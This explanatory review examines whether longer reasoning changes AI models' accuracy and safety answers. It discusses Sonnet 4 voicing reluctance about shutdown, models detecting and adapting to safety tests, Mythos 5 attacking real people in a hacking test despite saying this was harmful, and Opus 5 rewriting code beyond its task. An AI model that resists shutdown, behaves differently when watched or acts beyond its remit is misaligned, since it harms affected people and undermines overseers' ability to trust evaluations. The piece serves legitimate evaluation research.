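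Sonnet 4's other scores are evidence against a general drive to survive. A model that wanted to keep operating would have reason to want influence and resources, and to object to changes in its goals. But as Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, its scores stayed flat on 13 of the 14 other sets, including those for seeking power, seeking wealth and accepting changes to its goals, and were noisy on the remaining one. Flat trends are weaker evidence if nearly all the answers were already safe, since a small drive might not show up. Still, it is hard to see why longer reasoning would reveal a wish to survive and nothing else.

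Another possibility is that Sonnet 4 had learned a stock denial and gave a more reflective answer when it reasoned. The short answers read like a standard disclaimer, and the prompt encouraged them by telling the model, when reasoning was off, not to think and to answer directly. If so, the short answers were a poor guide to what the model would write if it considered the question, and the lower score doesn't mean that the model became more dangerous.

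Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about the fear of death and many stories about machines that don't want to be switched off. A model that writes at length about its own termination may draw on this material whether or not it has any preference, so its longer answer isn't necessarily a reliable report of an inner state. Researchers could check by having the model write equally long reflections about the shutdown of another AI system. If it expressed as much reluctance on that system's behalf, its words would be weak evidence of its attitude to its own survival.

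The two available answers also don't distinguish being sad about a shutdown from objecting to it. In the unplugging example, Sonnet 4 agreed that replacing it could be right but still chose "not okay", because it treated the question as one about feelings. A person who is sad to leave a job, but agrees that the replacement is better and leaves without fuss, could reasonably choose either answer. Part of the fall may therefore come from a change in how the model interpreted the question, not in what it would accept.

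Sonnet 4 may also have become less consistent. Its score of 47% is close to the 50% that random choice would give on questions with two options. A model could score 47% by answering every question almost at random, or by accepting shutdown every time on about half of the questions and objecting every time on the rest, which would suggest fairly settled views. Researchers have to ask each question many times to distinguish the two.

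### Different answers to the same question

Hägele and colleagues did this in January 2026, in their study separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They asked Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini safety questions from the same 2023 collection, repeating each question 30 times. They used both the original multiple-choice format and an open-ended one.

Sonnet 4 answered an open-ended question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt, which is a good reason to be careful with quotations like those above. A transcript in which a model expresses deep reluctance shows that it can give such an answer, but its next answer may be quite different.

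Open-ended answers have no single correct wording, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. They used an OpenAI model to convert each final answer, without its reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how far the 30 lists were spread around their average. The lists were more spread out on questions where the tested model reasoned for longer. In the multiple-choice format, inconsistency also made up a larger share of the errors on those questions.

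This measure of spread can't show how often the model's position on shutdown changed. Two answers that both accept shutdown, one on the grounds that the model has no feelings and the other on the grounds that a better assistant would help more people, would still be some distance apart. Counting how many of the 30 answers accept shutdown, object to it or refuse to take a side would show this better.

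The researchers also grouped the safety questions by average reasoning length instead of splitting the answers to each question, as they did on GPQA, so they were comparing different questions. A question about disconnection may be harder to settle than one about whether the model has internet access, and so prompt longer reasoning. Their results make it more plausible that inconsistency contributed to Sonnet 4's fall from 60% to 47%, but don't show that longer reasoning caused the inconsistency.

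Hägele and colleagues conclude from their experiments that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they add that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, its consistent errors may come to dominate as it becomes more capable.

An inconsistent objection to shutdown is less alarming than a fixed one, because the model can't easily carry out a long plan that it keeps abandoning. It can still do harm, though, since an agent that tried to prevent its shutdown in only 1% of runs would make about 100 attempts in 10,000 runs.

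### Statements and actions

These questions measured only what the model said about being shut down. It had no access to the machine it was running on, could not send messages and had no way to delay the shutdown. To test whether a model would act to preserve itself, researchers would have to give an agent an ordinary task, let it discover that someone plans to replace it, and see whether it interferes when it has the means. The agent could show more or less resistance than its answers suggest.

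A model's actions can differ greatly from its statements, as a recent incident unrelated to survival shows. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model tried to attack real people outside the test through software they might install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

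Someone who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have concluded that it recognised the harm and might have expected it to hold back. There is no reason to think answers about shutdown predict behaviour any better.

Anthropic's later safety documents rely on a much broader range of evidence than questionnaires. In its system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change was based on models' actions rather than their descriptions of themselves.

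The card for the 5.2 models includes tests that are closer to self-preservation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists evaluations of self-serving bias and of goal-guarding, which means trying to keep one's current goals from being changed. Goal-guarding is related to self-preservation but different from it, since a model might resist retraining to protect its current goals and still not object to being switched off once they are achieved.

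An overall rating can't show whether any of this changes with reasoning length. No published test appears to vary how long a 2026 model reasons and measure its response to being shut down, in words or in actions, so it isn't known whether Sonnet 4's 2025 result holds for current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limit of its assessment that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. Reluctance to be shut down that appears only after thousands of reasoning tokens would be an example.

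### Models that suspect a test

Giving the 953 questions to a current model at every effort level would be easy, but the results would be harder to interpret than in 2025. Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, and a blunt question about being unplugged, followed by two options, looks very much like a test.

Anthropic measures how often its models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a second model rates the transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1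 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

cheema objects that these figures don't show what the influence was. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and if it behaves worse, the audit makes it look more dangerous. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way in both cases, but according to cheema, the system card offers little or no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 manages this.

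Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the usual worry that such a model may give the answers its testers expect. On Survival Instinct, that would mean accepting shutdown. In the AISI incident, however, suspicion accompanied worse behaviour. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated.

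Suspicion of being tested is a particular problem for studies of reasoning length, because a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to consider whether it is being tested. Suppose that a model accepts shutdown 90% of the time when it suspects a test, however long it reasons. When it doesn't suspect one, its acceptance falls from 60% to 47% as it reasons for longer, as Sonnet 4's did. Apart from the 60% and 47%, the figures below are invented.

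| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in which the model suspects a test | 10% | 50% |
| Acceptance when it suspects a test | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptance when it doesn't | 60% | 47% |
| Overall acceptance | 63% | 68.5% |

The overall score rises by 5.5 points, even though longer reasoning makes the model more reluctant whenever it takes the question at face value. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the problem had gone away. The same arithmetic could also make an unchanged model look worse, if it treated the question as a game when suspicious and picked the more dramatic answer.

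Leaving out the answers in which a model suspects a test would not help much. If a model suspected a test in 95% of its answers to Survival Instinct, three attempts at each question would give 2,859 answers per effort level, of which only about 143 would be usable. The standard error of a comparison between two levels would be about 5.9 points, so even a fall as large as Sonnet 4's would be only about two standard errors. The remaining answers would also be an unusual sample, since they would come only from attempts in which the model did not mention a test. And a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its trace.

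The original questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training, along with discussions of how models answered. Gema and colleagues put an identifying string in their published data so that developers can filter it out, but this doesn't remove other copies of the questions. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also can't run with reasoning switched off, so they can't be tested in the condition where Sonnet 4 gave its plainest denials.

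A better test would put news of the shutdown inside a realistic task and vary both how long the model reasons and how much the task looks like an evaluation. If acceptance fell with longer reasoning by the same amount in the obvious and disguised versions, suspicion of being tested would be unlikely to explain the drop. The disguise is hard to get right because one inconsistent file or tool response can give the test away. Reading the reasoning traces would help check whether the disguise had worked, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, partly by reading these traces, are getting weaker.

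## Did newer models beat older ones when both took the same tests?

Gema and colleagues gave the same questions to nine models released between January and May 2025. Several were successive releases from the same company, so the results also let us compare older and newer models. They suggest some improvement in OpenAI's models, but only on one dataset, and no clear change in how often Anthropic's and Alibaba's models lost accuracy.

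### Ten trends for each model

Gema and colleagues summarise their main results as one trend for each model, task and condition. In each cell of the table below, the first symbol shows the trend when the researchers assigned the amount of reasoning, and the second shows the trend when the model chose how long to reason. The labels come from the first version of the paper, from July 2025.

↓ means results got worse with longer reasoning, ↑ means they got better, → means they stayed flat, and ~ means the trend was noisy, with overlapping margins of error. → also covers a few trends that the researchers call "saturated".

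| Model | Released (2025) | Misleading Math | Misleading Python | Grades, no examples | Grades, with examples | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | ↓ ↓ | ↓ ~ | ↓ ↓ | → → | ↑ ↓ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | ↓ ↓ | ↓ ↓ | ~ ~ | → → | ↑ ↓ |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | ↓ ↓ | ↓ ↓ | ↓ ~ | → → | ↑ ↓ |
| o3-mini | January | → → | ↑ → | ↓ ↓ | ↓ ↓ | ↑ ↓ |
| o4-mini | April | ↑ ↓ | ↑ → | ~ → | → → | ~ ↓ |
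| o3 | April | → → | ↑ → | ~ → | → → | ~ ↓ |
| QwQ-32B | March | ↑ ↓ | → → | ~ ~ | → → | ~ ↓ |
| Qwen3-32B | April | ↑ ↓ | ~ ~ | ↑ ~ | → → | ~ ↓ |
| DeepSeek R1 | January | → ↓ | → ~ | ↓ ~ | → → | ~ ↓ |

Each model's record is a count of its symbols. No model improved with longer reasoning when it chose its own reasoning length, so the half of the table covering those results has no column for improvement.

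| Model | Assigned: worse | Flat | Noisy | Better | Own length: worse | Flat | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
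| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 90 trends, 32 are inverse. But 21 of those come from the condition in which models chose their own reasoning length, which is weaker evidence that length caused the errors. Under assigned budgets, 11 trends are inverse and 11 are positive. Eight of those 11 inverse trends are from Claude models, two from o3-mini and one from R1.

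### Newer against older in each family

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are the fairest pair to compare, because they are in the same tier of Anthropic's range and came out three months apart. Sonnet 3.7 has six inverse trends out of ten, and Sonnet 4 has five. Sonnet 4 did better at predicting grades without examples, where its trends are noisy instead of inverse, but worse on Misleading Python when it chose how long to reason. Opus 4, like Sonnet 3.7, has six inverse trends.

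Even the small gain on grades is doubtful. Gema and colleagues write in their appendix that all three Claude models got worse on that task under assigned budgets, so Sonnet 4 may also have declined, but with wider margins of error.

The newer Claude models improved on Misleading Math in a way that the counts don't show. Sonnet 3.7 lost accuracy with even one distractor in the prompt, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy only with several, but all three models get the same downward arrow for this task.

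Some models also lost more accuracy than others. On the graphs of accuracy under assigned budgets, the axis for Opus 4 goes down only to about 85%, while the axes for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 go down to 60% or lower. Opus 4 therefore lost much less accuracy than Sonnet 3.7. But it also lost much less than Sonnet 4, which was released at the same time, so its size is as likely an explanation as its release date.

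The counts show the clearest advantage for newer models at OpenAI. Longer reasoning made o3-mini worse in five of ten trends, o4-mini in two and o3 in one. o3-mini and o4-mini are the closest match, because both are smaller, cheaper models and they came out less than three months apart.

However, four of o3-mini's five inverse trends come from predicting grades, with and without examples, for the same 500 students, so they are closer to one finding than to four. Without the grades task, o3-mini has one inverse trend, o4-mini has two and o3 has one. o4-mini's extra one is a mild loss on Misleading Math, where its accuracy stayed above 92%.

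The newer OpenAI models were steadier on one dataset, but there is little sign that they were steadier in general. On zebra puzzles, the older o3-mini looks slightly better, since it was the only one that clearly improved with more effort.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B are the only pair known to be the same size, at 32 billion parameters each. Both became less accurate as their reasoning grew longer on two tests, Misleading Math and zebra puzzles, when they chose their own reasoning length. Qwen3, the newer model, got better at predicting grades without examples as its reasoning budget grew, while QwQ's trend on that task was noisy.

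Two other results point in opposite directions. On trivial questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes, which the summary table leaves out, QwQ lost accuracy as its reasoning budget grew and Qwen3 gained. On Misleading Python, QwQ stayed flat, and Qwen3 lost accuracy with larger budgets according to the appendix, although the summary table lists its trend as noisy. The two models were released less than two months apart, so there is little reason to expect a large difference.

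**DeepSeek.** R1 was the only DeepSeek model in the study, so there is no older or newer release to compare it with. The researchers ran a compressed copy of R1 that stores each parameter in about four bits. Compression can change how a model behaves, so the results may not match those of the full model DeepSeek offered.

The study's main experiments also left out o1, so the OpenAI comparison starts with o3-mini. They included no Gemini models either, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was available from March 2025.

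### Why a better record may not mean a better model

A model that gets worse with more reasoning effort can still be more accurate than one that improves. On Misleading Python, all three OpenAI models improved with more effort and Opus 4 got worse, but Opus 4 was still more accurate than the other three after its decline.

Counting inverse trends also misleads when comparing models within a family. On Misleading Python, when the models chose their own reasoning length, Sonnet 3.7 was less accurate than the Claude 4 models, but its accuracy was fairly stable, so the count makes it look better. The Claude 4 models started higher, so their accuracy had more room to drop.

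The labels also depend on how precise each measurement is. Suppose one model's error in predicting grades rises by 0.06 points with narrow margins of error, and another's rises by 0.10 with wide ones. The first trend would be labeled inverse and the second noisy, although the second model's accuracy may well have fallen more. To show that a newer model's accuracy falls less, researchers would have to compare the two declines directly and give a margin of error for the difference.

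An upward arrow can also be misleading. On Misleading Math, Qwen3 and QwQ were more accurate with a little reasoning than with none, but their accuracy then levelled off. This is evidence that some reasoning helped them, but not that longer reasoning kept helping.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Across both conditions, 17 of the 30 Claude trends are inverse, compared with eight of the 30 for OpenAI. But the researchers could turn reasoning off for Claude but not for OpenAI's models, so the OpenAI trends would miss any accuracy lost between no reasoning and low effort. Gema and colleagues also found that models given the same instructions wrote different amounts, so one model may look more stable than another only because it lengthened its reasoning less.

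The range of reasoning lengths tested matters too, because in many cases accuracy rises with length before it falls. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) found this pattern across several models and benchmarks. It explains the decline with a simple probability model in which more thinking makes an AI model's output more variable. If a newer model reaches its peak later than an older one, a test that stops at 16,384 tokens may show only the older model's decline. The newer model would then appear to have no decline, even though its accuracy would fall at lengths beyond the test's limit.

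The opposite can happen if a newer model finds the questions easier. Zhou and colleagues found that the best amount of reasoning was smaller for easy problems than for hard ones. They compared problems within a single model, but the pattern may also hold when a stronger model attempts a problem that was hard for its predecessor. Its accuracy would then peak earlier, and more of the test would fall in the range where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The newer model could show more inverse trends than the older one and still be more accurate at every length.

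Despite these problems, the change from one distractor to several is good evidence that the Claude 4 models were harder to distract than Sonnet 3.7. But the models in each family were released at most three months apart, so the study can't show a trend over several generations. Finding one would require giving the same questions to later models.

### No known rerun on later models

No one is known to have rerun the 2025 task set on a model released after May 2025. Gema and colleagues announced their results in July 2025, and neither that announcement nor their project page reports tests of newer models. The journal version came out in December 2025, after the release of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its summary table covers the same nine models. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference doesn't mention any others.

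Someone may have run the tasks without publishing the results, or published them somewhere obscure. The questions and code are public, so AI companies could easily include them in their internal tests.

Two later studies reused some of the questions, but neither repeated the original tests on newer models. Lee and colleagues used Misleading Math again but did not compare reasoning lengths, and Hägele and colleagues gave the safety questions only to models from the original study.

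A complete rerun would take about 113,000 answers per model, because the main tasks, including the paradoxes, contain 7,512 prompts and each would be run three times at five effort levels. A much smaller test could still answer the most important question. On the same plan, the 500 Misleading Math questions with five distractors would require 7,500 answers per model, enough to detect a fall in accuracy of ten percentage points, about the size of Opus 4's.

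The tester should also rerun one of the 2025 models, if any is still available, because the controls on reasoning length have changed since then. If a new model lost no accuracy between low and max effort, the older model's results over a similar range of actual token counts would show whether the test could have detected a loss.

Other studies have varied reasoning length in newer models, but mostly with different kinds of task. The table below covers only tests that set at least two reasoning budgets or effort levels for the same model. It excludes studies that only ranked answers by length or compared reasoning on with reasoning off. The largest gaps in coverage are counting with distractors, where the Claude models lost accuracy most clearly, and questions about shutdown.

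| Kind of task | Tests published in 2025 | Tests published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors | Claude, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba models | None found |
| Predicting from weak clues | The same models (student grades) | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash (stock picking) |
| Logic puzzles | The same models (zebra puzzles) | GPT-5.2 (sudoku and other grid puzzles) |
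| Questions about shutdown | The same models | None found |
| Standard benchmarks | Models in the 2025 study (school arithmetic); several models in *Does Thinking More Always Help?* | R1-32B and s1-32B, by Zhou and colleagues; Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and others, by Sun and colleagues |

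## Do Claude models released in 2026 still score lower at higher effort?

Claude models released in 2026 usually score higher at higher effort, but Anthropic's own tests include two clear exceptions: Opus 4.6 on factual questions and Opus 5 on a coding benchmark. None of these tests repeats the 2025 tasks. Effort also affects how much an agent does. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort changes how many files the agent reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. A lower score at higher effort may therefore come from the agent's actions rather than its reasoning.

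### Opus 4.6 and the cost of guessing

The advice to lower the effort setting if Opus 4.6 overthinks was about cost and delay, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also describes a loss of quality.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could recall obscure facts without searching the web, and whether it would express uncertainty when it couldn't. The test used three sets of questions: 100Q-Hard, an internal set written by people; SimpleQA-Verified, from Google; and AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which covers 42 topics. Each answer counted as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main measure was the net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. Uncertain answers don't change the net score, so expressing uncertainty scores better than giving an incorrect answer.

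The model consistently did better with reasoning switched on. When Anthropic used a setting that encouraged it to spend more computation on each question, it gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score fell. Similarly, on ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages, high effort gave the most correct answers but a slightly lower net score.

These invented figures for 100 questions show how both can happen at once.

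| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Reasoning on, higher effort | 45 | 27 | 28 | 18 |

At higher effort, the model answers 12 more questions, with five more correct answers and seven more incorrect ones, so its net score falls. The simplest explanation is that it guessed on questions where it had previously said "I don't know", and most of the guesses were wrong. Some right answers may also have become wrong, which the totals wouldn't show.

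Whether this counts as a loss depends on the scoring. On a test that counts only correct answers, the model in the example improves from 40% to 45%. The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. Someone who checks every answer might prefer the higher setting, but a user who relies on the answers without checking them might want an even heavier penalty for errors.

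The cause is probably different from that of the 2025 losses, which occurred on tasks like counting an apple and an orange, where the model already had all the information it needed. Longer reasoning can't supply an obscure fact that a model never learned, but it can produce arguments for one guess over another, which makes the model more likely to give that guess.

It isn't clear whether later models have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports AA-Omniscience results by model, not by effort. Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and a 6% higher rate of hallucination (confidently stating something false). If those are percentage points, Opus 5 gained almost two right answers for each extra wrong one, so its net score rose. That ratio is much better than the one Opus 4.6 got from extra effort. Even so, Anthropic found a surprising number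 of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### Advice for Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Opus 4.7 introduced the xhigh setting, between high and max. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends it for most programming there. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic made high the default, describing it as the best overall balance, and told users that the model would spend more tokens at higher settings "to get better results".

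In its developer documentation, Anthropic advises using max on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 only if a developer's own tests show room for improvement at xhigh, because on most workloads max adds a lot of cost for a fairly small gain in quality. Anthropic warns about overthinking at max, but otherwise describes small gains at that setting, not losses. It also warns that Opus 4.8 may reason too little at low effort on moderately complex tasks.

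Advice like this is weaker evidence than scores, since it comes from the company that sells the tokens, which doesn't say what it measured. But according to the advice, both models keep to what the user asked for at low and medium effort, which suggests that they are more likely to do unrequested work at higher settings. With Opus 5, unrequested work began to lower scores.

### Opus 5 and code that a maintainer would accept

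FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, checks both whether a program works and whether the people who run the software project would accept the change. Most coding benchmarks check only whether the program works. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The full set of 150 tasks is called Extended, the hardest 100 are called Main, and the hardest 50 are called Diamond.

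The developers wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not accept a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Besides correctness, blockers can include scope. A scope check may limit which files or parts of a file the agent can change, or how many lines. Suppose a task has two blockers, passing the tests and changing no more than 20 lines. A one-character fix that clears both and meets 80% of the weighted criteria scores 80. The same fix with 34 lines of unrequested tidying scores 0, even if every line is an improvement.

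Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting and reports the average at the model's best setting. For Opus 5, the best setting was medium, with 53.4% on Main and 63.6% on Extended. Anthropic reports that the score declines above high effort. Extended contains all of Main, so the two results are not independent, and if the scores are close, one of the five settings could easily come out best by chance. But Anthropic treats the decline as real and has an explanation for it.

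Opus 5 scores lower at these settings because it tends to make more changes than the task requires, such as reorganising nearby code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* gives an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers. Opus 5 solved a task at low effort by changing one character, while at xhigh it solved the same task but also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

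Anthropic tested this explanation by adding a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, and Opus 5 recovered its performance on most, but not all, of the affected tasks. This is better evidence than the example because only the prompt changed. If extra effort had made Opus 5 worse at finding the fix, an instruction about scope shouldn't have helped much. It would help to know how the instruction affected scores at medium effort, because if it raised those too, some of the gap between medium and the top settings could remain.

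Anthropic concludes that the decline is "not primarily a model limitation". That is fair if it means that Opus 5 could still solve the problems, but somebody has to review those 34 lines, and a new bug is easier to miss in a larger change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps that nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. It advises developers to prompt the model to mention a better approach in a sentence and then continue with the task as asked.

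### Doing too much and being distracted

Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy in 2025 because they gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly with little or no reasoning. Any reasonable grader would reject those answers, such as a wrong count of an apple and an orange. On FrontierCode, Opus 5 can lose points even when its fix is right. That loss depends on the grading, since the same patch could get full marks on a benchmark that only runs tests.

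The FrontierCode loss may not require longer reasoning. Anthropic lists more comprehensive code comments among the possible effects of higher effort. Added comments count as changed lines, so they could help push a patch over a size limit. An agent that made the same edits after a very short reasoning trace would lose the same points.

In both problems, the model acts on material it should have left alone, whether a probability in a riddle or untidy code next to a bug. A single tendency to use everything available may explain both. Researchers could test this by adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant details to the 2025 counting questions and checking whether accuracy recovers at large reasoning budgets, as it mostly did on FrontierCode. The cautioned prompt that Gema and colleagues used doesn't test this, because it only added a note that the models needn't use the whole budget.

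### Does max do worse than xhigh?

Opus 5 also scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two other coding benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index and FrontierBench. The Decoder reported the drops from charts released with the model. FrontierBench is a set of 74 command-line tasks from the team behind Terminal-Bench, with an emphasis on science and engineering.

After reporting the two drops, The Decoder gives Lee's explanation about unrequested changes, but that explanation concerns how FrontierCode scores solutions. It could explain a drop on FrontierBench, a separate benchmark, only if the extra changes also broke something that FrontierBench's tests check.

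Opus 5's drop on FrontierBench could easily be due to chance. Anthropic ran each task five times at each setting, and the model averaged 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max. With 370 attempts at each setting, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 3.6 points, well above the 1.4-point gap. Anthropic also describes the two scores as within noise.

The gains between the lower effort levels are much too large for that. Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort and 39% at high. It used 64% fewer output tokens at low effort than at xhigh, and 19% fewer at high. Going from low to xhigh therefore took about 2.8 times as many tokens and raised the score by 19 points. Going from xhigh to max brought no measurable gain.

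This fits Anthropic's migration guide for Opus 5, which says that max effort can bring gains on the most demanding tasks, but that returns may diminish and the model may overthink simpler ones. The guide recommends retesting every effort level instead of keeping a setting chosen for an older model.

Opus 5 at low effort also beat Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% on FrontierBench. Anthropic similarly says that Fable 5 at lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. These comparisons show that the newer models are better, but they don't show whether higher effort lowers a model's score.

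### Tests on which higher effort helped

The table shows percentage scores that Anthropic and ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, report for particular settings. In the two ARC-AGI tests shown, the model sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and has to work out the rule. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists.

| Model and test | Low | High | Xhigh | Max |
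|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, FrontierBench | 25 | 39 | 44.4 | 43 |
| Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | – | 97.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | – | 88.3 | – | 90.4 |
| Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | 11.5 | – | – | 30.9 |
| Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | about 53 | – | about 60.5 | about 61 |

The 2.1-point rise on ARC-AGI-2 is small, though it is often the first counterexample to look at because the puzzles depend on reasoning and involve no code for the agent to tidy up. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists which of the 120 public puzzles the model solved at each setting. At max, it solved eight that it had failed at high and failed three that it had solved. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Only one of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles changed, and the model solved it at high but failed it at max. These results are good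 evidence against a large loss at max effort, but only weak evidence of a gain.

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that raising Fable 5's effort from low to max increased its FrontierCode Diamond score by 19 points and its cost per task from $5.35 to $19.00. The benchmark applies the same kind of scope checks that lowered Opus 5's score, so those checks alone don't guarantee a lower score at higher effort.

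Fable 5 may be better than Opus 5 at keeping to the task, but the difficulty of the tasks could also explain the contrast. Opus 5's scores on Main and Extended imply that it averaged 84% at medium effort on the 50 easiest tasks. When a small fix already earns most of the marks, extra changes can raise the score only a little but lower it a lot. On Diamond, even Fable 5 at max effort got less than a third of the marks. Many attempts there score zero, so additional work can raise scores much more.

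Fable 5.1 scored about eight points higher on Humanity's Last Exam at max effort than at low effort, and each question cost more than seven times as much. The step from xhigh to max contributed only about half a point of that gain and raised the cost by 46%. Martin notes that this half-point gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Martin still warns that high effort can make answers worse, as well as slower and more expensive, because deliberation helps only "while there's still evidence to find". That would fit Opus 4.6's results on factual questions, where the model couldn't look anything up. But Martin gives no scores showing that Fable 5 or 5.1 got worse on any task.

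Sun and colleagues found a drop for Claude Sonnet 5 on long software tasks, but it is weaker evidence of a loss because chance could easily have produced it.

### Drops that come from the test

Anthropic has also found a drop in scores at high effort that came from formatting errors rather than worse answers. It tests Claude on DRACO, a set of 100 research questions from the search company Perplexity that the model answers with written reports. In earlier evaluations, the model had to put tags around the finished report so that the grader could find it. At high effort, models sometimes left the tags out, and the grader scored complete reports as if they were empty.

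Anthropic changed the procedure so that the model writes its report to a file. Control runs showed that this recovered the lost points without otherwise affecting the scores. Someone who saw only the original scores could have concluded that longer reasoning made the reports worse. Omitting the tags is still a mistake that would matter to a developer whose software relied on them, but it is a much smaller problem than worse research.

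Output limits can also lower scores at high effort. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad at max effort, with up to 256,000 tokens per attempt. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three models judged all 24 to be correct. One of those solutions came from a retry at lower effort, because the attempt at max effort had used up all its tokens. The perfect score therefore doesn't come entirely from max effort, and it would have been lower if Anthropic had counted that attempt as a failure.

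Safety filters also complicate some comparisons. When a filter flagged a request on FrontierBench, Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in 4% of attempts by Opus 5 and 26% of attempts by Fable 5. Longer runs make more requests, so higher effort may trigger the filters more often and leave more of the work to an older, weaker model. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by effort, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is probably small for Opus 5 but could matter for Fable 5.

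### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium when it released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Earlier Opus models default to high. Anthropic does not say it made the change because high effort lowers scores. Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting, so the lower default may simply keep cost and waiting time down.

In Martin's test on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, lowering Opus 5.5's effort from its starting setting to low cut its reasoning tokens by about 84% and changed its accuracy by less than a point. Most of its reasoning at the starting setting was therefore wasteful rather than harmful overthinking on this test.

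In another of Martin's tests, a request for more reasoning still caused errors in Opus 5.5. Martin planted one outdated instruction in each of six prompts for a customer-support task, such as "verify twice" or an order to reason in a scratchpad before acting. Removing these instructions raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Part of the gain came from the scratchpad prompt, which had led Opus 5.5 to write a tool command inside its reasoning on three support tickets and never carry it out. The rest came from fixing problems unrelated to reasoning length, including a setting that the model no longer accepts and two contradictory rules about refunds.

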